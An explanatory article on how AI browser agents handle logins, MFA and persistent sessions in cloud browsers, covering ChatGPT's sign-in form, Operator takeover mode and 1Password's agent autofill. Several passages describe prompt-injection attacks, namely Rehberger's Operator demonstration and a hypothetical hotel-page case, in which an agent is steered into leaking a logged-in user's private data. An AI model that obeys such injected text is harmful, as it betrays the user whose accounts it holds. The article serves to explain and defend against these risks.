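# Authentication and multi-factor login for AI agents in remote browsers

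## How logging in works, and what changes when the browser runs on another computer

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a user's task. Many of the tasks people would like to delegate, such as fetching a bill or moving an appointment, require logging in to their accounts on websites. Login pages are designed to admit only the account holder and keep out everyone else, including software. How an agent logs in, and how much it can do afterward, depends partly on how login works and partly on where the browser runs, which is increasingly on a server that belongs to the company offering the agent.

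A user might ask an agent to download last month's invoice from a utility company's website. Logging in requires a password and then a six-digit code.

### The errand without an agent

To log in by hand, the user opens the utility's website, types an email address and a password, and presses a button. The browser sends both over an encrypted connection. A well-run site stores only a scrambled value computed from the password, so it repeats the computation on the submitted password and compares the results. If they match, the site shows a second page for entering the code. The user reads the six digits from a phone, types them in and reaches the account page, where the invoice can be opened in a couple of clicks.

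The password and the phone are two factors, or kinds of proof of identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules for federal agencies, and companies borrow much of its vocabulary. The current edition of the rules is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. NIST's *Glossary* lists three kinds of factor: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proofs of at least two different kinds. A password followed by the name of a first pet is not MFA, because both are things the user knows.

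After the user logs in, the site generates a long random string, called a session cookie, and sends it to the browser, which stores it and returns it with every later request. Without the cookie, the site would have to ask for the password again on every page. When the user comes back later to check a meter reading, the browser sends the cookie and the account opens without a password or code. This works until the user logs out or the session expires. NIST's *Session Management* provides for two time limits, one on the length of the whole session and one on how long it can stay inactive.

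NIST says that cookies "are not authenticators". A cookie shows that the sender has a particular string, not who is at the keyboard, and anyone who has an ordinary session cookie can use the session. MFA therefore protects the login, but afterward the account is about as safe as the place where the cookie is stored. Newer schemes tie the session to a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen cookie much less useful.

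### Codes, taps and keys

The six digits are a one-time code, a short number valid for one login, and the user can get it in several ways. For a text-message code, the site generates a random number and sends it to the phone. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the number must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Many sites email the number instead, which NIST does not allow. An authenticator app needs no message, because the app and the site share a secret, the TOTP seed, and each computes the same short-lived number from it and the current time.

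A push approval sends a request to the user's phone, which the user accepts with a tap instead of entering a number. Attackers learned to send these requests repeatedly until the victim accepted one to make them stop, and NIST now wants a number to pass between the login screen and the phone before an approval counts. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The site sends a fresh challenge, the user's device signs it, and the signature works only for the site where the user registered the passkey.

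Security engineers call that last property phishing resistance, which NIST defines as a login method's ability to keep secrets from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. Passwords, texted codes and app codes all lack it because a person can type them into a convincing fake. For the same reason, they are easier than passkeys to use with agents, since they work just as well when someone types them into a browser in a distant data centre.

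### Who is this, and what may they do?

Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorisation determines what that user may do. On a consumer site, anyone who gets through the login can usually do whatever the account holder can, so a session used to view an invoice may also allow someone to change the bank details or end the contract.

Sites can limit what a login allows. Some require step-up authentication, a fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, even from someone who is already logged in. The utility, for example, might require a new code before any change to the bank details. A site can also let the account holder grant a scope, a named and limited permission such as read-only access to bills. People who log in themselves have little reason to care about these limits, but they matter when somebody else logs in for them to fetch one invoice, because the login opens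 the whole account.

### How an agent uses a browser

A browser agent works in a loop. In the version described in OpenAI's *Computer use*, software sends the model a screenshot, the model returns one or more actions, and the software carries them out in the browser and sends back a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model returns no more actions. Each action is simple, and in one example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude returns a left click at the point 512, 742 on the screen and then a request for another screenshot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browser agents, distinguishes agents that use screenshots from agents that read the page's underlying text and structure, and from hybrids that do both.

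The first screenshot of the errand shows the utility's front page, and the model clicks the login button. The next shows an empty password field, which the model can't fill in because the password isn't in its input. The user could put the password in the instructions, but then it would pass through the model and might well stay in the conversation record.

There are two common ways around this. In a hand-off, the agent pauses while the user logs in. With OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, the user takes control of the agent's browser, and OpenAI captures no screenshots during that time. In credential filling, software other than the model enters the password or code into the page, so the model need not see it.

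Either way, the loop then resumes, and the model receives whatever the agent opens in the account, including the invoice and probably a name, an address and a payment history. Large commercial models run on their makers' servers, so this information leaves the user's laptop even when the browser runs there.

### The browser moves to a server

A cloud browser runs on a provider's server, in a virtual machine or container, which is a walled-off share of that server. It has its own cookies and profile, both empty at the start. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's cloud browser uses none of the open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or existing sign-ins on the user's device. Even if the utility's cookie on the user's laptop is valid for another month, the cloud browser does not have it, so getting the invoice requires a full login with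 the password and code.

That login also looks unusual to the utility. Many sites use risk-based authentication, which compares each login with earlier ones. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) describes the usual method, in which the site calculates a risk score from features such as the network address, browser type and time of day. The site accepts a login from a familiar device and place without further checks, but otherwise asks for extra proof, such as confirmation of an email address, or may block the login altogether.

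A cloud browser can trigger several of these checks at once. Microsoft, whose Entra service handles logins for organisations, flags unfamiliar addresses, networks, locations, devices and browsers. It also flags pairs of logins from places too far apart for the user to have plausibly travelled between them in the time. A correct password from a new machine in a distant data centre, while the user is logged in at home, closely fits both descriptions. Another Microsoft check compares the location of the device requesting a login with that of the phone approving it, to help distinguish genuine logins from ones an attacker started. Those locations also differ when a user at home approves a cloud browser's login.

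As a result, the user may have to enter an extra code that they never need on their home laptop. They may also get no access at all, since OpenAI warns that a site may block its cloud browser even when the same site works normally in the user's own browser.

Encryption protects the password and the invoice between the utility and the browser, but not inside the browser. A browser on a laptop runs on the user's own machine, but a cloud browser runs on the provider's, so the provider is technically able to read what passes through it, whatever it has promised. NIST requires that session secrets stay out of reach of intermediaries between the site and the user's "endpoint". A cloud browser arguably meets that rule, because NIST counts virtual environments as endpoints, but that is little reassurance to a user who does not control the endpoint. A provider can choose not to store passwords and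 can hide them from the model, but the cookie has to stay in the cloud browser if the login is to last. OpenAI says it does not keep the password, but the session remains on one of its computers, as Notebookcheck pointed out in August 2026 in *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

In return, the user can start the errand on a phone, switch the phone off and find the invoice later. Login rules were not designed for work that continues without the user. NIST has sites ask users to authenticate again from time to time to confirm that they are still present, and between those checks, activity in the session resets the inactivity timer. If the timer only tracks requests, an agent clicking through old invoices will reset it even when nobody is there. The limit on the whole session still applies. When it runs out, or when the utility asks for a new code, an agent that depends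 on a hand-off has to stop until someone responds.

### An agent in the user's own browser

The alternative is to have the agent use the browser where the user is already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* extension does this by letting Claude read, click and type in the user's own Chrome, with the sessions that are open there. If the utility's cookie is still valid, the agent doesn't need a password, a code or the login page, and the utility doesn't see an unfamiliar device. An agent on a home computer sends its requests from a home network, and Wang and colleagues note that neither the network address nor the browser's description of itself then distinguishes the agent from a person.

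The drawback is that an agent sent to fetch an invoice can also reach the user's email, bank and work accounts in the same browser. Browsers normally separate sites by origin (the scheme, host name and port that identify a website), so a script from one origin cannot read the pages of another. Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that an agent gets round this separation because it reads a page on one origin and acts on another in the next step, which makes it a channel between them. Anthropic advises users of the extension not to use it for banking, health records or anything that involves credentials.

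Where the browser runs and whose profile it uses are separate choices, and vendors combine them in different ways. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* compares three combinations that OpenAI offers: a Chrome extension that works with the user's existing profile, a browser inside the desktop app that runs on the user's computer but keeps its own cookies, and the cloud browser, which is remote and has a separate profile. *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents*, from Browser Use, a company that makes software for browser agents, describes a fourth, in which a user copies the cookies from a personal browser into a cloud one and each website then treats the agent as the user. This saves the login, but it has the main drawbacks of both local and remote agents because it puts the user's open sessions on somebody else's machine.

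Agents do not always do what their users ask, partly because a model takes in the user's request and the text of web pages through the same channel and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an AI model wrongly follows as if it were its user's instruction. OpenAI tells developers to treat page text, emails and documents as untrusted and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. Anthropic has built defences into its extension but says they "aren't foolproof". How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on which logged-in sessions the agent can reach. A cloud browser that has only ever logged in to the utility exposes one account, and each login to another site adds one more.

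### Acting as the user, or for the user

In every arrangement described so far, the agent uses the user's own login. The standard term for this is impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definition: when A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting for B with rights that B has passed on. The credential can then name both of them. The specification allows limits on impersonation, for example on time or scope, but a login to an ordinary consumer account rarely comes with limits that would help here.

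When the agent impersonates the customer, the utility's records show the customer logging in and downloading an invoice. If the agent changes the tariff by mistake, the records show the customer doing that too. Under delegation, the utility would recognize the agent as a separate party with permission to read invoices. It could refuse the agent anything else, and could cut it off when the customer withdrew permission, without affecting the customer's own login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues for a general move toward delegation. It criticizes browser agents for impersonating people at the level of the screen, where the controls that companies have built for programs do not apply.

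Websites can sometimes distinguish browser agents from people in practice. Wang and colleagues recorded how seven agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse on a test website, and trained a classifier that detected all seven agents. The bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web-security company, detected one. Some agents also identify themselves. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, and OpenAI tells site owners that the security firm HUMAN checks those signatures automatically. Still, a utility company that recognises an agent does not know whether the customer wanted an invoice or a new contract. Delegation would provide that information, but it needs the website's cooperation, and Browser Use acknowledges that no login system made for agents is widely used yet.

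### Four questions

When the user fetches the invoice by hand, they have the password and the phone, and they approve the login by typing in the code. No model takes part, and the login leaves a cookie on the user's own laptop. When an agent fetches the invoice, the system's designers have to decide who holds the secret, what the model can see, who approves the login and what access remains afterwards.

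The password may stay with the user, a password manager or the operator of the browser, or, at worst, be included in the model's input. The model may see the login itself or only the pages behind it. NIST treats a one-time code partly as a sign that the user intends to log in, because a person normally has to do something to supply it. If software supplies the code, that sign is lost. OpenAI accepts the user's original request as approval to log in to a site the user asked to visit, but wants a new confirmation before an agent changes account permissions. Downloading an invoice takes a minute, but the session used to download it can stay open for weeks on a machine the user has never seen, and can be used for almost anything the account allows.

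## Signing in to ChatGPT's cloud browser through a separate form

OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, handled login pages by giving the user control of the browser. The cloud browser OpenAI launched in July 2026 could not log in to websites. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI added a sign-in form that lets the user supply a password and a code without operating the remote browser and without exposing the password to the model. The invoice errand resembles one of OpenAI's examples, signing in to a utility account to compare plans.

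### Taking over Operator's browser

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), its model read screenshots and used the buttons, menus and text fields of ordinary websites. The browser ran on a virtual machine. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, told it not to ask for credentials or payment methods unless absolutely necessary, and to have the user enter them "using takeover mode" when it did need them.

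Takeover mode gives the user control of the remote browser. The browser sends a live picture of its window to the user's screen, and the user's clicks and keystrokes are sent back. The user types the password into the utility's login page, enters the six-digit code from the text message and returns control to the model. The model then receives a new screenshot of the account page and continues. OpenAI kept takeover mode for Operator's successor, which the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as a combination of Operator's remote browser, a research tool and a terminal for running code.

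Because a person logs in, a takeover can handle most of what a login page may contain, including a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) or a security question the user forgot to mention. A one-time code also still shows that the account holder is present, since they read it and type it in themselves. But the user has to be available when the agent reaches the login page, and then has to control the browser through an image of it, often on a phone. The privacy also ends when the user hands back control, so if something private is still on the page, the model sees it in the next screenshot.

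### From no logins to a form

OpenAI also offered an agent in its own browser, Atlas, but in 2026 it moved those functions into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Atlas was due to stop working on August 9, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. Its replacement for delegated web tasks was the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer jobs.

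At launch, this browser opened only public pages. It did not accept credentials, and it could not use autofill or a password manager or make payments. It could save cookies but not use them to sign in to an account. OpenAI warned that a task would stop if a site required signing in or paying. An agent sent for the invoice would have reached the utility's login page and, at best, returned a link to it.

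That made the agent useless for the errand, but it also meant that injected instructions could not make the agent misuse a logged-in website. Some private information was still accessible, because ChatGPT could combine what it did on public pages with data from connected apps such as email.

The restriction lasted only weeks. TechDevNotes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), an unofficial log of changes to the product, lists tasks on signed-in websites among the release notes for August 25.

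### How the form works

Suppose the user makes the request from a phone. If ChatGPT has not used the utility's website before, by default it asks for permission to open it. The agent opens the front page, finds the login page and pauses. A second model checks the sign-in request, and where the information would go, for signs of phishing or deception before the user sees the request. ChatGPT then presents its form. Before typing anything, the user can review the website's address and a preview of the site's own sign-in form, and inspect the live page.

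The user enters an email address and a password, which go directly into the remote browser. If the utility requires the six-digit code, the user enters that too. Once the account page opens, the agent resumes in the signed-in session and looks for the invoice. This is still a hand-off, but as in credential filling, software puts the password into the utility's page. If the agent gets stuck, it falls back on takeover by asking the user to control the browser. The user can also request control at any time.

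OpenAI says that the username and password entered in the form "are not visible to the model" and that ChatGPT does not store them. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI does not use them for training either. The statement about visibility does not mention the code, although OpenAI also says more broadly that credentials entered in the form go directly to the remote browser. The omission matters little in practice, because a thief cannot reuse a code that has already worked once.

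The password still passes through a browser on one of OpenAI's computers. The promise covers only what the user enters in the form. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security advice site, points out that it doesn't cover a password pasted into the chat or left in a document.

The form did not work well at first. A reviewer for the Apple news site MacStories tried it the day after the release and reported the results in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. In Safari on a Mac, the reviewer could not get it to work at all. Some websites' security measures blocked the login, and at other times the takeover screen froze or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer used the form to log in to a site with a simple username and password, and the agent answered questions from the account. Apple's dashboard for affiliate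 links required a CAPTCHA, so the reviewer had to take over and solve several challenges by hand before the agent pulled the data and analysed it.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended logins to its dots, assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a dot can use a login saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, and that the user approves the login instead of typing it.

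### The session that stays

After the login, the utility's session cookie remains in the cloud browser. OpenAI says the authentication "will persist for future tasks until it expires". The utility sets the expiry, which could be an hour or several months away. If the session is still valid when the next invoice is due, the agent can fetch that invoice without a new login.

The session also carries over to the user's other devices. After signing in to two sites on an iPhone, the MacStories reviewer could use both from a Mac, because the cloud browser was still logged in. Someone who broke into a user's ChatGPT account could therefore probably use the agent in every other account where it had an open session. A site may require a second factor at login, but after that the user's account there is only as safe as their ChatGPT login.

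OpenAI gives users three settings for the websites that the agent may visit. "Always ask", the default, requires the user to approve each new site. "Auto approve" has ChatGPT review the address and pause only if it seems unsafe, and "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, allows every site. Users can also allow or block particular sites, and those choices override the general setting. These permissions are unlike scopes because each one covers a whole website.

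A separate layer limits what the agent does there. ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation" in the chat before an action that would be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal or account commitment. OpenAI has used this approach since Operator. Operator's instructions, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (January 2025), required the model to get final approval for purchases, deletions, edits to data, messages and account changes, among other things, but not for intermediate steps such as putting an item in a shopping cart. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI now has the user take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

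On the utility's website, then, the agent should download the invoice without asking, ask before it switches the tariff, and leave a change of password to the user. A confirmation in the chat somewhat resembles step-up authentication, but it is weaker because it requires no fresh proof of identity and shows only that whoever is using the ChatGPT account agreed. OpenAI requires more for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, its payment feature. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user authorises each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and a substitute payment credential hides the card details from the agent and the shop. Each use of a card in Wallet therefore needs a new approval, while one login can serve for many tasks.

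To sign the agent out, the user opens the cloud browser's settings and clears the cookies for one site or for all of them. The next task that needs the account then requires a new login. Clearing a cookie deletes the browser's copy but does not necessarily end the session on the utility's side, so a copy somebody had already made could keep working until the utility stopped accepting it. Many sites have a button that logs out all devices, which is more reliable. The user has to remember to take either step. In February 2025, Willison was nervous that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, since it is "easy to forget" to erase them.

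Persistent sessions matter more as agents start work without a direct request. On the day it launched signed-in tasks, OpenAI also let scheduled tasks start in response to a new Gmail message, a Slack message or activity on GitHub, though TechDevNotes reports that actions needing approval still pause. OpenAI advertises dots as a way to get help "before you ask", and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. The user may have approved the login weeks earlier, thinking only of a single invoice. When an incoming email can start a task, anyone who knows the address can influence when the agent runs and some of what it reads.

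### What a hidden password protects

Hiding the password from the agent removes one serious danger, though other risks remain. If the password were in the model's input, an injected instruction could get the model to reveal it. The thief could then log in from anywhere the site didn't require a second factor, and could try the password on the user's other accounts, since people reuse passwords. Hiding the password also prevents the agent from changing it and locking the owner out on sites that require the current password to set a new one.

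But an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need the password, because the agent is already logged in. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. In one attack, Operator went to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was still logged in, and took the private email address from the account. It then leaked the address by entering it in a text box. Web pages can read text as it is entered, so the leak can happen before the agent presses any button that would require confirmation.

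A similar attack on the invoice user could start on another website. Suppose that a month after the login, the user asks ChatGPT to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to fetch the user's home address from the utility account and enter it in a search box. Under the default permission setting, ChatGPT might not ask the user first, because the utility is no longer a new website and neither reading an address nor typing in a search box seems hard to reverse. The model might well recognise the trick and refuse. If it did not, the form that hid the password during login would not protect the address.

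Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on the current cloud browser. Notebookcheck noted that it was not among the AI browsers that researchers attacked in August 2026. OpenAI has added defences since Rehberger's test. For a later version of Operator, built on its o3 model, OpenAI listed further training against injections, a monitor that checked the current screenshot and paused the agent if anything looked suspicious, and refusal of the highest-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it required "Watch Mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent. Dots get a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A check outside the main model is better than instructing the model to ask the user first, because a model that follows an injected instruction may ignore its other instructions.

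It is hard to judge how much these defences help the user of a signed-in cloud browser. OpenAI's help page says that the safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" but doesn't give a success rate for attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reported that when OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas after finding new attacks in its own tests, it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

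OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions rather than broad access and vague directions, Fortune (2025) reported. "Download the September invoice from this website" is safer than "sort out my bills" because it leaves the model less room to mistake a stranger's request for part of the task. However, a specific instruction doesn't limit what the agent can do in the signed-in session. The sign-in form protects the password, and therefore any other account that uses it, but leaves the utility account about as exposed to a misled agent as signing in by takeover would. For a monthly errand, the user could reduce that exposure by clearing the utility's cookies as soon as the invoice arrives, but would have to enter the password and code again next time.

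### Judging a form that an agent presents

The sign-in form also relies on the user to notice when something is wrong with the page behind it. OpenAI advises users to check website addresses and sign-in previews, and lets them do so, but the user did not choose the page. People who log in without an agent usually start from a bookmark or an address they know, whereas an agent may have followed a search result, an advertisement or a link in an email, and the user sees only where it ended up.

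A preview does little to help users spot a fake login page, because the fake can be an exact copy of the real one. Users are left to check the address, but even a legitimate address may look odd, since many companies send customers to another firm's website to view and pay bills, and few customers know which domain that firm uses. Some of the usual warnings are also missing. A password manager in the user's own browser normally wouldn't offer to fill in the password on a fake site, but that warning is lost when the user types into a form that belongs to ChatGPT. People who trust ChatGPT may also trust whatever page the form is connected to.

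The form can protect users from fake address bars better than a takeover can. A web page can fill the whole window with a fake browser, including an address bar, and a user viewing a picture of a remote browser is unlikely to notice. ChatGPT's form can show the address outside the page, where the page cannot draw over it. This works as long as the address comes from the browser itself and not from the model's reading of the screen. OpenAI's help page does not specify which.

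The review model is meant to catch what users miss. It can check every address equally carefully, while a user in a hurry to get an invoice may not. But it can make mistakes, especially with pages that attackers have designed to get past it, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many phishing pages it catches or how many genuine ones it flags. The user also knows some things that the model may not, such as which company supplies their electricity and whether the task should require a particular login. For example, a request to sign in to an email account while the agent is fetching a utility bill should make the user suspicious, however genuine the page looks.

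People are unlikely to stay that alert. An agent that regularly runs into login pages will present many forms, nearly all harmless, and people may tire of them as they did of push approvals. A user who has also seen glitches such as frozen screens, missing panels and repeated CAPTCHAs, as the MacStories reviewer did, has less reason to be alarmed by a strange login page.

OpenAI's checks make a mistake less likely, but this way of logging in is still not phishing-resistant. If both the user and the review model miss a fake page, the form sends the impostor the password and then the six-digit code, which the impostor can use immediately on the real site. One kind of phishing attack also gets victims to do what this login requires, which is to enter a password and a code in a browser on someone else's computer.

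## How 1Password fills in a password that the agent does not see

Password managers protect against fake login pages by saving each password with the address of its site and not offering it on other sites. 1Password, a Toronto company whose software keeps passwords in an encrypted vault, has adapted this defence to browser agents. When an agent reaches a login page, the user approves a request and 1Password's software enters the password and login code into the page. The software then reports to the model only whether this worked.

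1Password has released three versions of this feature. Secure Agentic Autofill, from October 2025, was for cloud browsers run by Browserbase. 1Password for Claude followed in July 2026, and 1Password for Agents, in October 2026, extended the feature to personal agents from Meta, SpaceX and others. The Claude version is the easiest to follow because everything except the model and the website is on the user's Mac.

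### From request to approval

1Password for Claude needs the desktop apps of both companies and a browser extension from each. Suppose the user asks Claude for last month's invoice, and the utility session in Chrome has expired. (If it were still open, Claude would go straight to the bills and 1Password would play no part.)

The user must first pair the Claude and 1Password desktop apps, which only has to be done once. To stop another program from impersonating Claude, 1Password checks the app's code signature, cryptographic data that macOS uses to confirm who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. The signature must be valid, the app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. The user then confirms the pairing for one 1Password account with a fingerprint or the account password.

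Pairing does not release any passwords. Each time Claude starts a new agent session, the Claude app gives the session an identifier and 1Password issues cryptographic keys tied to it. The session must prove that it holds those keys with every later request, so a session that is comparing hotels cannot access a login approved for the session that fetches the invoice. 1Password likens this to OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. 1Password trusts the Claude app to identify the session, much as a site with such a button trusts Google to identify the user.

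At the login page, the agent sends a request that describes what it is trying to do and can include a short reason, such as "to download the September invoice". 1Password treats every field of the request as an untrusted claim. It searches for matching logins based on the request and displays the request as plain text, but does nothing else with it, so the contents can't trigger the release of a password or imitate 1Password's own windows. This caution makes sense because a prompt injection may have shaped the request. Malnick (2026), in *How 1Password secures agent architectures*, argues that the conventional software around the model has to handle secrets and enforce the rules until someone can prove that agents' intentions are consistently honest.

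The 1Password desktop app then shows a prompt with the matching login already selected. The user can approve that login, pick a different one, add others or refuse. The user confirms the choice with a fingerprint. Approval releases only the selected logins, only to that agent session, and only until the session ends.

### Filling the form while Claude is paused

The desktop app sends the approved login to 1Password's extension in Chrome, encrypted so that the software relaying it can't read or change it. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It deletes this copy when the agent reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

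The 1Password extension offers to fill in passwords, and an agent could click on those offers. While Claude controls a tab, 1Password therefore removes its suggestions, notifications and other controls from the page. The company calls this Agentic Mode, and it works even for people who have never connected 1Password to Claude.

Next, 1Password compares the page's address with the websites saved in the login, and it fills in the form only if they match. ChatGPT's sign-in form uses a model to look for phishing, but has no saved address to compare with the page's. If Claude followed an advertisement to a perfect copy of the utility's website, 1Password would not fill in the password, even if the user had approved the request without looking.

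However, the check depends on the saved address, which users can change. When the expected login does not appear, 1Password advises users to edit the item's website to match the sign-in page. This is the right fix if the utility has moved its billing to a new domain, but it would remove the protection if the site is fake. Users can also copy the password from the vault and paste it in, although 1Password can warn them when they do this on a site they have not saved.

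The password is readable in the page only during the fill. Software that reads the page can get the password even though the field displays dots, so Claude stops reading and tracking the page until 1Password reports a result. 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, 1Password clears every value it entered before reporting the failure. Either way, the fields should no longer contain the password when Claude resumes.

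The utility then asks for the six-digit code. If the user has saved the TOTP seed in the same login, 1Password can compute the code and fill it in too. The first approval should cover this, since it lasts for the whole session. The user does not need to find their phone, but anyone who got into the vault would have both the password and the code, so the second factor adds less protection than it would on a separate device.

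Claude can list the approved items and see each one's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it. Cohen and Culea (2026) write in the launch announcement, *1Password for Claude*, that Claude never sees "the vault item, password, or one-time code". This is slightly too strong, since Claude sees those parts of the vault item. They might matter for a login titled "Divorce lawyer", but they matter little for a utility bill, as the account page reveals much more.

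The announcement also says that access ends when the task is complete. Access to the saved login does end then, but the utility's session cookie stays in Chrome, and the nine-hour limit doesn't apply to it either.

### When the login page is on a provider's server

With 1Password for Claude, the password leaves the Mac only to go to the utility. That isn't possible with a cloud browser, because the login page is open on the browser provider's computer and the password has to reach that computer too.

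*Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes 1Password's first solution, Secure Agentic Autofill. Browserbase runs a version of the 1Password extension in its cloud browser, and the 1Password app on the user's device sends the approved login to it over an encrypted channel. During setup, 1Password checks that it is dealing with director.ai, the website of Browserbase's own agent. The two sides exchange new key material after every fill so that a later break-in does not expose earlier fills.

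The user must approve each fill. Browserbase cannot list or change the user's saved logins, but 1Password warns that Browserbase may be able to tell whether a matching login exists, even if the user refuses the request. For some websites, such as a clinic's or a dating service's, the existence of an account is itself private.

1Password describes both the local and the remote channel as end-to-end encrypted, but the ends are in different places. For Claude, both are on the user's Mac, so 1Password can say that secrets "never pass through the agent provider's infrastructure". It could not say the same for Browserbase, where one end is the extension in the cloud browser, which has to decrypt the password on the provider's computer to type it into the page. The user has to rely on the promise in Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* that credentials do not reach the model or the company's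 logs.

On October 22, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, a platform for many companies' agents. One of the first agents on it was Meta's Muse, which runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with a built-in browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). For the user, the steps are much the same as with Claude. The agent proves its identity with a digital key, the user approves the login on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form. Once the website accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential so that the agent cannot read it.

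Browser Use, a 1Password partner, publishes instructions for developers who run their own agents in its cloud browsers and want users to log in with 1Password. The developer uploads a copy of the 1Password extension and loads it into the browser. After each user connects an account, the developer's server stores access tokens and a key for that user. When the agent needs a login, the developer's software creates a request and shows the user a link that opens the 1Password app. The prompt in the app closes after two minutes.

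If the user approves, the developer's software checks that the page's origin still exactly matches the approved one, then tells the extension to fill the form. The software has to pause the agent and block screenshots and any other reading of the page until the extension finishes. Browser Use also tells developers to keep session recording off, keep untrusted extensions out of the browser, and avoid logging the commands sent to the browser, since they contain the token and key.

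Encryption cannot enforce these rules. If a developer leaves session recording on while fixing a bug, customers' passwords could end up in a video without any attack. Users of a remote version therefore have to trust the operator of the cloud browser and the developer of the agent, including the server where the developer stores tokens and keys. Meta is both the operator and the developer. If a start-up runs its agent on Browser Use's servers, users have to trust both companies, though they may have heard of only one.

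Users may also have to approve access less often with the remote version. 1Password for Claude has no standing approvals, so it prompts the user again in each new session. Browser Use tells developers that an approval stays valid for 30 days, during which they can fill in the same login again without asking the user. For a monthly invoice, the user would approve access about once per bill, but the agent could also log in on any day in between. 1Password tells customers only that how often they have to approve access "may vary by integration".

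In ordinary use, 1Password never fills in a login without the user's input, even when only one login matches, partly because that input helps to prevent phishing. A repeat login under a 30-day approval happens without that input, so only the address check is left to help prevent phishing. Browser Use also lets developers connect a whole vault so that an agent can use it without any human approval.

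### The risks that 1Password accepts

The design gives good support to the claim that Claude never sees the password, as long as every part works as described. 1Password lists four risks that it does not try to eliminate, and some directly affect this claim.

One risk is that an attacker who can run software on the Mac with the user's own privileges can interfere with the protections. This is a familiar limit of password managers, and an agent on the same Mac does not change it much. A cloud browser adds a second computer that could be compromised, and the user cannot inspect it.

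1Password verifies the Claude app when the user pairs it, then relies on the app to describe its agent sessions accurately. An attacker who took over the app could use it to request logins, but 1Password points out that the user would still have to approve each one in a prompt that names the app. The prompt would help the user catch an unexpected request, but it would help less if the attacker waited for the user to request the invoice and approve the login as usual. A compromised app might also read the page during the fill, when it is supposed to leave the page alone. 1Password says that the agent "sleeps" at this point, which suggests that the pause depends at least partly on Anthropic's software.

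Users also have to trust 1Password's own extension. The researcher Guy Fischman found that it would provide sign-in details for 1Password's website to more of the company's web addresses than necessary, including some that hosted marketing pages on other companies' platforms. An attacker would first have had to take over one of those pages, which 1Password says did not happen. The company shortened the list of addresses in version 8.12.21, and 1Password for Claude requires version 8.12.28 or later.

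The third accepted risk is that any script running on the page can read the password once 1Password has filled it in. Many commercial websites load scripts from other companies for analytics, advertising or customer chat, and a malicious one could copy the password just before 1Password submits the form. It could also copy a password that the user typed by hand, and would probably have more time to do so.

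A badly made or malicious page could also show the password to the agent, for instance by repeating it in an error message after the login. Cohen and Culea say that 1Password checks the page for exposed secrets after filling in the password. This check should catch a password displayed as plain text, but it might miss one that a script had disguised first.

1Password takes no responsibility for what the agent does after logging in, and leaves this to the agent maker's safeguards. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* warns that "browser-based AI still carries risk".

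1Password describes this less carefully in its marketing than in its security documentation. In the October announcement, its chief product officer, Aashish Tripathi, said an agent should be able to do its job without "permanent access to everything behind the account". But a login to an ordinary consumer site opens the whole account, and 1Password does not control how long the session lasts.

### Whether people will read the prompts

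All these versions rely on the user to refuse requests that don't make sense, but people who see many harmless prompts may get used to approving them.

Experience with push approvals supports this. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and the contractor eventually accepted one of the approval requests. Microsoft reported that year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. That rate is low, but it is still useful to an attacker with thousands of stolen passwords.

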